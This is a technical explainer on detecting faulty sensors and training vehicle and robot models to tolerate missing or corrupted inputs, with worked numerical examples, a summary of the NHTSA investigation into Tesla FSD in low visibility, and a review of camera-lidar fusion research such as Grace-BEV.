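The standard way to compare sensors is the residual test. A model predicts each sensor's reading from the other sensors, and the residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. The system divides the residual by the spread expected from healthy sensors and flags the result if it exceeds a threshold, often 3.

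The conditional distribution that fills gaps also supplies the numbers for this test. With the air at 3 °C, the vehicle's model expects a road temperature of 0.75 °C, with a standard deviation of 3.05 °C. If the road sensor reports 12 °C, the result is

(12 − 0.75) / 3.05 = 3.7

Healthy sensors would produce a deviation this large less than once in 4,000 readings, so something is probably wrong.

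A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Healthy readings exceed a threshold of 3 about 0.27% of the time, or about four false alarms a day if the vehicle checks once a minute. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces this to one false alarm every 11 days, but the check then no longer flags the reading of 12 °C.

Small faults are hard to detect from a single reading. A bias of 4 °C is only 1.3 standard deviations, so a threshold of 3 standard deviations catches it in about 5% of readings. Averaging helps if the bias persists. Over 16 nights with unrelated weather, the standard deviation of the average residual falls to 0.76 °C, which makes the same bias more than five standard deviations. Averaging over a single night helps much less, because the same clouds affect every reading. Drift can also go undetected if engineers keep refitting the model to recent data, because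 the model will learn the drift as normal.

Certain weather also hides some faults. A road sensor stuck at 12 °C appears to work when the air is at 10 °C, because the model then predicts a reading of about 8 °C.

### Why two sensors are not enough

The result of 3.7 shows that the road and air readings are inconsistent, but either sensor could be at fault. Reversing the test doesn't identify which one. From a road at 12 °C, the model predicts air at 12.6 °C with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the air reading of 3 °C is also 3.7 standard deviations off. Checking each reading alone doesn't help either, because both are less than one standard deviation from their averages.

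When two sensors disagree, a third can reveal which one has failed. Suppose the vehicle has a second air thermometer, which normally differs from the first by about half a degree. The table shows how many standard deviations apart each pair of readings is for two possible readings of the second thermometer.

| Pair | Second thermometer reads 3.4 °C | Second thermometer reads 12 °C |
|---|---|---|
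| First and second air thermometer | 0.8 | 18 |
| First air thermometer and road | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Second air thermometer and road | 3.5 | 0.6 |

In the first case, both large values involve the road sensor, so it has probably failed. In the second, both involve the first air thermometer, so that sensor has probably failed. This reasoning assumes that only one sensor has failed. If both air thermometers were behind the same iced-up grille, their readings could match and both be wrong.

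### One false reading can spoil the other predictions

Predicting each of 11 signals from the other ten takes 11 models, but a single autoassociative network can do a similar job. Engineers train it to reproduce its inputs as outputs, and they make a middle layer narrow, with perhaps four numbers for 11 signals. The narrow layer prevents the network from simply copying every input, so it has to rely on how the signals relate to each other. A false reading doesn't fit those relations, so the network reproduces it badly, and the difference between input and output serves as the residual.

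The false reading also passes through the narrow layer, where it distorts every output. The smallest example has two temperatures and a middle layer of one number. If both inputs are rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, a linear network trained to minimise squared error learns to output their average for both. The air reading of 3 °C becomes −0.83 and the false road reading of 12 °C becomes 0.86. Their average is about 0.01, which corresponds to 8.1 °C for the air and 6.1 °C for the road. The healthy air sensor therefore seems 5 degrees too cold, and the road sensor seems only 6 degrees too warm, although the road sensor's error is probably about 11 degrees.

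A false reading has less effect on each output when there are more sensors. With 11 equally correlated inputs and the same one-number layer, it would shift each output by only an eleventh of its error. But signals on a real vehicle aren't equally correlated, so a false reading most distorts the predictions for the few sensors closely related to the failed one, which are also the most useful for detecting the failure.

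### Several faults at once

One repair is to discard the reading with the largest residual, predict the others again without it, and repeat until the remaining readings agree. This usually works for a single fault, but it can fail when two faulty sensors agree with each other.

Suppose five thermometers measure the same air, and healthy ones agree to within 1.5 degrees. Three are healthy and read 2, 3.5 and 3.5 °C, while the other two share the same bias and read 6 °C. If the system predicts each reading as the average of the other four, the healthy thermometer at 2 °C has the largest residual, 2.75 degrees below its prediction. The system discards it and is left with two readings of 3.5 °C and two of 6 °C, with no way to tell which pair is healthy.

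The reliable method is to test groups of suspect sensors together. Discarding any one of the five thermometers still leaves a disagreement. Of the ten possible pairs, only discarding the two thermometers that read 6 °C leaves three readings that agree. Each group needs its own set of predictions, and the number of groups grows quickly. With 30 inputs, there are 4,525 groups of one, two or three suspects, and 174,436 if up to five faults are allowed.

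The search can also produce more than one answer. Discarding the three healthy thermometers leaves two that agree, because both read 6 °C. The usual rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest faults. If each thermometer fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, it is 99 times as likely that only a given pair failed as that only the other three did.

There is also a limit on how many faults any search can isolate. Suppose k numbers describe the true state of the vehicle, and any k healthy sensors are enough to calculate them. To guarantee the right answer with up to f faulty sensors, whatever their errors, the system needs at least k + 2f sensors. With that many, if two explanations fit the readings and each involves at most f faulty sensors, at least k sensors are healthy under both. Those sensors allow only one state, so both explanations must give the same state. For the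 thermometers k is 1, so five of them can cope with two faults. A car whose 11 signals depended on five underlying numbers could cope with three. Measurement noise makes the real limits tighter.

### What voting assumes

Preferring the fewest faults amounts to taking a majority vote, and the case for voting looks very strong on paper. Suppose five cameras each judge whether the road ahead is clear, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three cameras are right, which has a probability of

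0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

So five mediocre cameras give an answer that is right 99.1% of the time.

Now suppose there is fog 5% of the time, and all five cameras are wrong in it. Each camera is right 94.7% of the time in clear air, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. The majority is now right only 94.9% of the time, with about six times as many errors as before. Adding more cameras can't raise the figure above 95%. Testing each camera separately would not reveal this, since each scores 90% in both cases, so engineers have to measure how often the cameras fail together.

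Majority voting can identify the wrong sensors as faulty when several share a power line. If a drop in voltage biases three of five sensors in the same direction, the system accepts their readings and discards the correct ones from the other two.

Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. For example, radar still works in fog that blocks a camera's view. Some networks that combine cameras and lidar learn to give an unreliable sensor less weight without explicitly identifying a fault.

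### Moving to test a sensor

A robot, unlike a fixed instrument, can do something and see how its readings change. Murphy and Hershberger (1999), in *Handling Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe an architecture called SFX-EH that uses this ability. When sensing fails, it generates possible explanations and tests them through the robot's actions. The explanations cover the sensor, the surroundings, and the assumptions behind the task. The method needs only a partial model of how these affect each other, so the designers don't have to list every cause of every failure.

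The vehicle with the two conflicting thermometers could do something similar by driving into a garage known to be at 18 °C. The reading from a working air thermometer would rise towards 18 °C, while a road sensor stuck at 12 °C would stay there. The garage's temperature takes the place of the third sensor.

In SFX-EH, the type of failure determines the recovery. The robot may switch to another way of sensing or behaving, recalibrate a sensor or actuator, or take a corrective action. If all the remaining explanations lead to the same recovery, SFX-EH skips the diagnosis. This is sensible because if a vehicle would ignore its road sensor either way, it doesn't matter whether the fault is in the sensor or its cable. Murphy and Hershberger ran the system on two robots with different sensors and tasks. But testing by moving takes time, and a car on a motorway can't always stop for a test.

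A system with only one sensor can't check its readings against another sensor's, but it can try to judge the quality of its input. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) did this in *Introspective Perception* for a small drone that flew through a forest using one forward camera. The drone's software used the images to decide which of a set of flight paths would hit a tree. During data collection, the team also used a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably, and recorded how often the two systems agreed about the paths. They then trained a separate network to predict this rate of agreement from the images and the motion between them, without using the main software's output.

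In flight, the network gives each image a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the drone stops following its plan and moves sideways, up or down without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score falls. Daftry and colleagues chose these movements by hand because sudden rotation and bad exposure were known weaknesses of the vision system. The drone can fly without a second sensor only because the team used one during training. The network also had to learn from recorded failures, so it may miss kinds of failure that the recordings don't contain.

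### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in fog and glare

Tesla also has to detect degraded sensors on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility degrades the cameras' view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether this detection software works.

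NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The agency later redefined it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

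On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

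An alert this late is nearly useless, because a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking.

A camera-only car has no radar to check its cameras against, and fog affects all its forward cameras at once, so it can't rely on the majority of them being right. The software has to recognise bad visibility mainly from the images, as the drone did, without raising too many false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras in 10 of every 1,000 hours of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce 9.5 hours of justified alerts and 9.9 hours of false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts, so a manufacturer has a reason to make the detector less sensitive.

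In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off, including how often the detector is right and wrong, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause. NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why.

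Tesla holds the driver responsible. It has told NHTSA that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times (NHTSA, 2025), and Newsday reports that it has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers so. That is a fair point, since a driver can see fog through the windscreen. But the driver can't see how well the cameras are working in it, and has little reason to expect trouble from a car that has already handled light fog ten times. Tesla has also been less cautious in its publicity than in its manuals. NHTSA's letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

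Musk has also defended the removal of radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with their eyes. Radar can be a problem: if it often disagrees with the camera and the software can't tell which is right, the second sensor may make the software's decisions worse. But the disagreement is useful for detecting a failure, even if the car can only slow down and alert the driver. The comparison with human drivers is also incomplete, because people usually notice when the sun dazzles them.

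Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, it wouldn't solve fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

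The nine crashes show that the detector can miss common conditions, but not how often it does. NHTSA's list includes only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a timely warning prevented one. It may also be missing some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. So far it has expressed concern about the software but has not formally found a defect.

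Tesla had given NHTSA a file titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA's July letter described as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded, and NHTSA has asked for the tests and internal messages behind the file. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including this one. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a police car on 13 October, treats the visibility investigation as ongoing and lists no recall arising from it.

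## Training a model on missing and faulty inputs

A vehicle that fills in missing readings must detect which sensor has failed, and the tests for that can miss small biases and slow drifts. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by removing or corrupting some inputs during training. The model then learns to produce a good output from incomplete or faulty inputs, without a separate step that estimates the missing reading.

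For missing inputs, the program hides readings with random masks, just as it does to train a network that fills gaps, but it scores the network on its final output instead of on the hidden readings. It adjusts the network f to minimise the average, over complete records x with correct outputs y and over masks m, of

loss( f(m ⊙ x, m), y )

where m ⊙ x is the record with the hidden readings set to zero. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible output for each pattern is the average of y over all records with the same remaining readings. In the ice example, this is the averaged prediction, and the network produces it in one run.

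Training on missing and faulty inputs also stops a model from relying on one sensor when it has two. Suppose a vehicle has two road sensors that always agree. A linear model estimates the road temperature by multiplying each reading's distance from the 6 °C average by a weight and adding the results to the average. Weights of 1 and 0 give perfect estimates, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so training on complete records doesn't favor either pair. Suppose the first sensor then fails on a road at −2 °C, and zero replaces its distance from the average. With weights of 1 and 0, the estimate is 6 °C. Equal weights give 2 °C, which halves the error.

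If training removes each sensor 10% of the time, the best weight for each is 1/1.9, or about 0.526. With one sensor left, the estimate is 1.8 °C. With both working, it is −2.4 °C, which is slightly too cold, because the same two weights apply whether or not a sensor is missing. A network that receives the mask can avoid this compromise by treating these cases differently.

### Modality dropout

A modality is one kind of sensor data, such as camera images or laser scans. Modality dropout removes whole modalities at random during training. It is based on ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside a network. *ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a network that recognises gestures from depth video, greyscale video, body pose and sound. The full training loss is the sum of the losses for every subset of the modalities, which has 2^K terms for K modalities.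 Computing them all at every step would be slow, so ModDrop trains on one random subset at a time, setting each modality to zero with a fixed probability. Before this stage, the network learns from each modality separately, so every part already works alone. The method won a 2014 gesture-recognition contest with 17 teams.

Neverova and colleagues also analyzed how dropping inputs affects a simple one-layer network. It adds a term to the training error that contains only products of signals from different modalities. These products average out to about zero when the signals are unrelated, but when the signals are correlated, the term ties their weights together, much as happened with the two road sensors.

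In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied random dropping of inputs to driving. Their network steered a car on an empty track in a racing simulator, using three groups of inputs: position and motion data, laser scans, and camera images. Dropping each group independently half the time would leave the network with no inputs in one sample out of eight, so they drew instead from the seven combinations with at least one group present, each equally likely at the start.

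They also made up for missing inputs by multiplying the remaining ones by the total number of input values divided by the number still present. For the two road sensors, this factor is 2 when one fails, so weights of 0.5 give exactly −2 °C whether one or both are working. During training, they added a further penalty when different combinations of sensors led to different steering or acceleration, so that a car would not jerk if it lost a sensor in mid-corner.

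Liu and colleagues trained a network with dropout, and its score fell by 9.8% when they added noise to the sensors. Another system's score fell by 51.7%, but that system consisted of three single-sensor networks and a controller that chose between them, so dropout was not the only difference. With all sensors working, the network trained with dropout scored slightly lower than the same network trained without it.

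The method has since spread to physical robots. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, dropped random groups of sensors while training two-legged walking robots and robot arms, and report that training took hardly any longer. How the sensors are dropped may not matter much. *Hypnos* (2026), a model of sleep recordings, divides the sensors into random groups during training and lets the network combine signals only within a group. Every sensor belongs to a group, so no data is wasted. This grouping performed about as well as random dropout, though its developers had expected it to do better.

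Removing a sensor's data during training prepares a network for a sensor that stops sending data, but a failed sensor may also send false data. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares the two faults using π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In 20% of training samples, a black frame replaced one camera's image. The test then froze a camera, so that it kept delivering an old image, which looks valid, unlike a black frame. Blackout training raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen, and from 0.0% to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen. That is a large gain from training on a different fault, but the robot still failed often.

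### Pretraining on simulated faults

Brandt and colleagues set out to train on false readings as well as missing ones. Their network estimates a racing car's sideways velocity from 11 other signals. Together with the forward velocity, this gives the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going:

β = arctan(sideways velocity / forward velocity)

A car moving forward at 20 metres per second and sideways at 1 has a sideslip angle of about 2.9 degrees. Stability control uses this angle to decide which wheels to brake, but the instruments that measure it directly cost too much for ordinary cars.

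The network receives one second of data at a time, as 20 readings from each of the 11 signals. Training has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the program damages part of the data and trains the network to restore the original values. It splits each batch of samples into three equal parts and uses one kind of damage in each:

- Mean: the signal's average replaces the true readings.
- Bias: the program adds a constant offset, drawn at random from between −3 and 3 standard deviations of the signal.
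- Noise: the program adds a new random error to every reading, with the same standard deviation as the signal.

The damage covers about 10% of the values, in stretches that average 20 readings, which is the length of the whole window. The score is the average squared difference between the restored and true values, calculated only on the damaged values, so copying healthy readings doesn't improve it. Unlike the networks that fill in missing readings, this one doesn't receive the mask, so it also has to detect faults from the disagreement between signals.

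In the second stage, Brandt and colleagues keep the encoder, which turns the 11 signals into an internal summary. They replace the part of the network that restores readings with a small network that estimates sideways velocity. They freeze the encoder's weights and train only the new part, so further training on healthy recordings can't undo what the encoder learned about faults.

The recordings come from expert drivers racing a 1963 Corvette. Brandt and colleagues trained their network on one track and tested it on further recordings from that track and from a second one. They compared it with a network that had no pretraining and with one trained only with mean replacement, the usual method. In the main tests, they damaged one of the eleven signals at a time.

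With every sensor working, the new network beat the non-pretrained network on the familiar track and matched it on the unfamiliar one. On both tracks, it did best of the three networks when a signal had a bias of one standard deviation. Pretraining helped only a little with noise. When a signal was replaced with its mean, the network trained only on mean replacement did best, as expected.

That same network, pretrained on one kind of missing data, handled a biased signal on the new track worse than a network with no pretraining. When Brandt and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, its performance on unfamiliar faults varied a lot, while the network trained on all three kinds of damage performed consistently. An engineer who tests these networks only by blanking out inputs would choose the one that handles a miscalibrated sensor badly.

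Brandt and colleagues also doubled each signal, a scaling fault that was not in any network's training, and the network trained on all three kinds of damage again did well. This fault resembles bias, which that network was trained on, because many signals barely change within a second, and doubling a nearly constant signal adds a nearly constant offset. For the same reason, they use bias as a stand-in for drift, outliers, trimming and scaling over short windows. When they left bias out of the pretraining, performance became less reliable on scaling faults too. For slower signals or longer windows, they suggest training on more kinds of fault.

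Their network also beat both alternatives when several sensors were faulty at once. However, they say coupled errors need more study. Each pretraining sample contained only one kind of damage, so the network was never trained on, for example, a biased steering sensor together with a noisy accelerometer.

### A Lexus on a test track

An error in an estimate matters more when a car acts on the estimate, because the error changes how the car moves and so changes the next sensor readings. Brandt and colleagues therefore tested their method in a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself at racing speed around a skidpad, an open area for testing how cars handle. A network estimated the sideslip angle from the car's other sensors, and the controller used the estimate to drive. The team then corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time with heavy noise, a bias or a constant value.

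With a network without pretraining, the safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual edges of the track on the second. Noise made the network's angle estimates jump about, and bias shifted them badly. With the pretrained network, the estimates stayed close to the true angle and the car stayed on course.

Corrupting the forward-velocity sensor made the car unstable with the pretrained network too. The other network, which was running alongside without controlling the car, produced estimates that became even worse. Brandt and colleagues point out that their training gives every signal equal weight, although some matter far more to the controller, and suggest changing the weights. Reweighting might help if the network has had too little practice with forward velocity, but it won't help if the remaining sensors don't contain the missing information.

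The test shows that the method can keep a real car on course through faults that disrupt an ordinary network. But it covers only one car and one manoeuvre, and the team injected the faults through software. It therefore provides little evidence of how the method would handle physical damage, such as a stone breaking a wheel-speed sensor and damaging the cable next to it.

### The cost when every sensor works

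A later benchmark by much of the same team gave less favorable results. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested their pretraining method on nine data sets, including air pollution, heart rate, batteries, a simulated chemical plant and racing cars. They applied ten kinds of fault at 20 levels of severity, to one sensor at a time, and gave the models no information about which sensor was faulty.

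All the neural networks in the table below are versions of the same transformer. Adversarial training means training on the input changes that damage the output most. XGBoost and CatBoost add up the outputs of many small decision trees instead of using a neural network, and they were not trained on faults. The percentages are calculated from the benchmark's published averages and show how much each model's error differs from that of the transformer with ordinary training.

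| Model | Error with healthy sensors | Average error with one faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with sensor dropout | +27% | +10% |
| Transformer with adversarial training | +33% | −3% |
| Transformer pretrained on simulated faults | +20% | −11% |
| XGBoost | +9% | −19% |
| CatBoost | −2% | −21% |

Brandt and colleagues measure robustness mainly as the ratio of the error under faults to the error with healthy sensors. All three kinds of special training lowered this ratio, but it can also fall because the error with healthy sensors rises. Sensor dropout lowered the ratio from 1.72 to 1.48, yet the model trained with it had a higher error than the ordinary transformer both with and without faults.

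The decision trees handled faults better than any of the specially trained networks, with little or no drawback. One likely reason is that a tree only checks whether a reading is above or below certain thresholds, so a false reading beyond the last threshold has the same effect however extreme it is. For a vehicle with a few dozen numerical inputs, engineers should try trees before anything more complicated.

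Pretraining on faults worked best on the racing data, where the team had developed it. There its error stayed below that of always guessing the average under every fault. On the heart-rate and chemical-plant data, it did no better than that guess even at the mildest fault level, 5% of the maximum. With healthy sensors, its heart-rate error was about 15 beats per minute, compared with about 7 for the ordinary transformer. On the racing data, its error with healthy sensors was 30 to 40% higher than the ordinary transformer's, although the 2025 paper had found no such increase. The benchmark treats each racing session separately, which may partly explain why the results differ.

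Sensor dropout looks much better when a fault detector is available. If the system identifies the faulty sensor and replaces its signal with the average, the error of the network trained with dropout rises by only 3.4% on average, the smallest rise of any model on all nine data sets. The network was trained for this situation. However, the figure assumes a perfect detector, and the network's error before any sensor fails is higher than the ordinary transformer's.

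*Versatile graceful degradation framework for bio-inspired proprioception with redundant soft sensors* (2025) combines fault detection and estimation in a simulated robot leg. Forty stretchy sensors measure the length of four muscles, and a network estimates the knee angle from their readings. A separate network predicts the reading each sensor would give if it were healthy. It uses only the commands sent to the muscles, so a broken sensor can't affect the predictions for the others. The system replaces any reading more than three standard deviations from its prediction with zero. With 30% of the sensors degraded, the average error in the knee angle rose by less than 1.91 degrees.

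### Combinations absent from training

There are about 5.6 billion ways to lose 12 of 40 sensors, so training the leg's network can't have covered more than a tiny fraction of them. The network still works because neighbouring sensors measure nearly the same thing. One of its layers keeps only the largest value in each group of neighbours, so a zero in place of a lost reading has no effect as long as one healthy sensor in the group remains. The racing car's 11 signals overlap much less, so its network has to learn to work without each group of them.

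Random masks give it surprisingly little practice. Suppose training hides each of the 11 signals independently 10% of the time. (Brandt and colleagues mask in blocks, so this is only an illustration.)

| Signals hidden | Possible patterns | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 11 | 38% |
| 2 | 55 | 21% |
| 3 | 165 | 7% |
| 4 or more | 1,816 | 2% |

Almost nine tenths of the possible patterns of missing signals together make up only 2% of the samples. A given set of four signals is missing about once in 21,000 samples, and a given set of six about once in 1.7 million. Hiding each signal half the time would make all patterns equally common, but the network would then receive a complete set of signals only once in 2,048 samples. That would be a poor choice, because a car nearly always has every sensor working.

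*REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026) describes the same imbalance in medical records, where patients have had different sets of tests. Existing models do worse on rare combinations of tests, because the training adjustments that would help with them increasingly conflict with those for common combinations, which dominate because they have more examples. REMIND repeatedly raises the weight of combinations with large errors. If one combination has a loss of 0.8 and another 0.2, an update can multiply the first one's weight relative to the second's by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Vehicle engineers can fix the imbalance more easily, by deleting signals from complete recordings to create examples of any combination of missing signals.

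But reweighting doesn't help with a combination that never occurs in training. To find out how a model handles one, researchers have to keep some combinations out of training and test on those. Many studies of missing sensors don't do this. *MuteBench* (2026) uses the same distribution of missing data in training and testing, and *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) considers only one missing modality at a time. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* also leaves multi-sensor faults to future work. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) did include tests with more failed sensors than the training examples had.

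Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on eye-examination data with four modalities. They removed certain combinations of modalities from training and then measured how well the model handled them. They report good performance after retraining the final layer and the router, which decides how to combine the model's specialised subnetworks. This is useful for a hospital that starts offering a new set of tests and can collect some examples first. It would not help a car that loses three sensors on a motorway, because the car would have no examples of the new combination and no time to retrain.

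*ZeroMAG* (2026) is closer to the car's situation because it needs no retraining. It generates small add-on networks that let a large model of EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity) also use other signals. For unseen combinations of familiar signals, it achieved 89.7% of the improvement from supervised training. For example, if supervised training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, ZeroMAG would reach about 79%. For types of signal left out of the generator's training, it achieved 82.6% of the improvement, though the model must already have a component that can read such signals.

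These results suggest that a network can handle many combinations of missing inputs that weren't in its training, at least when it has learned each signal well and the signals carry overlapping information. But they come from medical data, where the model is told which inputs are missing, and an average over many combinations can hide a few on which the model fails badly. A car maker could run the same test on its own recordings by training one network with samples in which, say, all four chassis accelerometers fail together, training another without them, and comparing the two on that failure. The difference in error would measure how much accuracy is lost by leaving that failure out of training.

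## Combining cameras, lidar and radar when one of them is lost

A car with cameras and a lidar can lose all its images or all its lidar data. Training can easily include both cases, but several leading detectors detect no objects once the lidar stops. Lidar measures position so much more precisely than a camera that a network trained on both comes to depend on the lidar.

### Merging images and lidar points into one map

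A lidar point has coordinates in metres, but a camera pixel gives only a direction. To combine the two, many detectors convert both into a top-down map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. The map is a grid, and each cell holds numbers, or features, that describe what is there.

For lidar, a program sorts the points into small boxes of space, a network summarises each box, and the summaries go into the matching cells of the map. For an image, the detector first has to estimate distance. A common method called Lift, Splat, Shoot uses a network to estimate how probable each distance is for each part of the image, then spreads that part's features along the line of sight in the same proportions. If a patch of red paint is 70% likely to be 20 metres away and 30% likely to be 25, the cell at 20 metres receives 70% of its features.

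The detector then joins the two lists for each cell end to end and passes them through further layers, which output a box around each car, pedestrian or other object. Without lidar, the detector has to fill the lidar part of every joined list with placeholder values, usually zeros, so the later layers receive very different inputs from usual (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023, *UniBEV*).

Suppose a map cell contains a car, with a lidar feature of 1.0 and a camera feature of 0.4. The network computes 0.9 × lidar + 0.25 × camera and reports an object if the result is above 0.5. With both sensors the result is 1.0. Without lidar it is 0.1, so the network misses the car even though the camera image hasn't changed. Nothing in training pushed the camera's weight higher, because the lidar always worked. The same thing happens in every cell, so losing one sensor can remove every object from the map.

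The dominant sensor is sometimes the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five models that combine cameras with radar in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They found that damaged images did much more harm than damaged radar data, because the models rely mainly on the images.

### From 66.9 to zero

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured the collapse and proposed a remedy, Grace-BEV. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and mAP averages the results over ten object types and four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres.

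| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BEVFusion-MIT) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Standard, trained with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Two other standard detectors also fell to 0.0 without lidar, and reached 34.2 and 34.7 with Grace-BEV's additions.

Surprisingly, the network trained with dropout scored 12 points lower without cameras than the standard detector, which had not been trained to work without them. Other researchers got more from dropout with versions of the same detector. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, report about 68 with both sensors, 32 without lidar and 63 without cameras. Wang and colleagues got 58.7, 22.6 and 49.1, training without the usual data augmentation. The versions and training settings differ, so these results don't contradict each other. But if Yan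 and colleagues' result is typical, dropout alone recovers nearly as much as Grace-BEV, and most of the 20-point gap in the table comes from a weak baseline.

### Two camera paths, a router and a gate

Grace-BEV can place image features on the map either by using lidar measurements as a guide to distance or by using the images alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished detector without lidar, forcing it to use one path at a time. It scored 0.0 with the lidar-guided path and 31.6 with the image-only path. The images and all later layers were the same in both tests, so the collapse here came from how the guided path places image features.

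A small network, the router, decides how to mix the two image maps. It takes the average and the maximum of each lidar feature over the whole map, puts them in a list s, and computes

α = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · s))

image map = α × (guided map) + (1 − α) × (image-only map)

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, z = 1.45 gives α = 0.81, the average α with a healthy lidar. Without lidar, the average falls to about 0.49.

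That last figure is hard to reconcile with another test. When the lidar sends nothing, the router should receive the same empty map for every scene and output the same α each time. Fixing α at 0.5 should therefore change almost nothing, but it cut the score from 32.8 to 24.1. Setting α to zero gave 31.6, the same score as the image-only path, so simply switching to that path when the lidar fails completely would achieve nearly all of the gain.

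The router is more useful when the lidar is damaged than when it is lost entirely. With only 4 of the lidar's 32 beams left, the detector scored 46.9 with the router and 32.6 with the image-only path. A hand-written rule based on the density of lidar points came close to the router, at 45.3.

The router doesn't change the lidar's own features, which go directly to the merger. If F is the joined list of lidar and image features, the merger computes

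gate = σ(G(F))

merged map = A(gate ⊙ F)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. G is a small network that also takes neighbouring cells into account, and A converts the result to the size that the later layers expect. Each feature gets its own multiplier between 0 and 1, so the merger can suppress lidar features that have become useless. The multipliers start at about 0.5, which leaves training free to move them up or down.

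When lidar was missing, the model scored 12.1 with neither the router nor the gate, 15.5 with only the gate, 28.5 with only the router, and 32.8 with both.

### Three phases of training

Zhang and colleagues train the detector in stages, so that the image-only path works before the lidar can dominate it:

1. The image-only path starts from a finished camera-only detector and trains without lidar for one pass through the data.
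2. The program freezes the image and lidar networks and trains only the router and the merger, for three passes. Half of the samples contain both sensors, a quarter lack lidar and a quarter lack images.
3. All the parts train together for three more passes, in very small steps, with the same mix of samples.

When they trained the whole system at once instead of in phases, it scored 4.8 without lidar and 41.6 with both sensors. The score with both sensors is far below the standard detector's, so this version had probably not finished learning, which would mean the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the phases. A fairer test is to leave out only the second phase, and that version scored 65.1 with both sensors and 21.4 without lidar.

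The mix of samples also matters. When no samples lacked lidar in the second and third phases, the score without lidar was only 5.2. The detector's image path had worked without lidar in the first phase, but the router and the merger had never had to rely on it. Removing lidar from 10% of the samples raised the score to 22.1.

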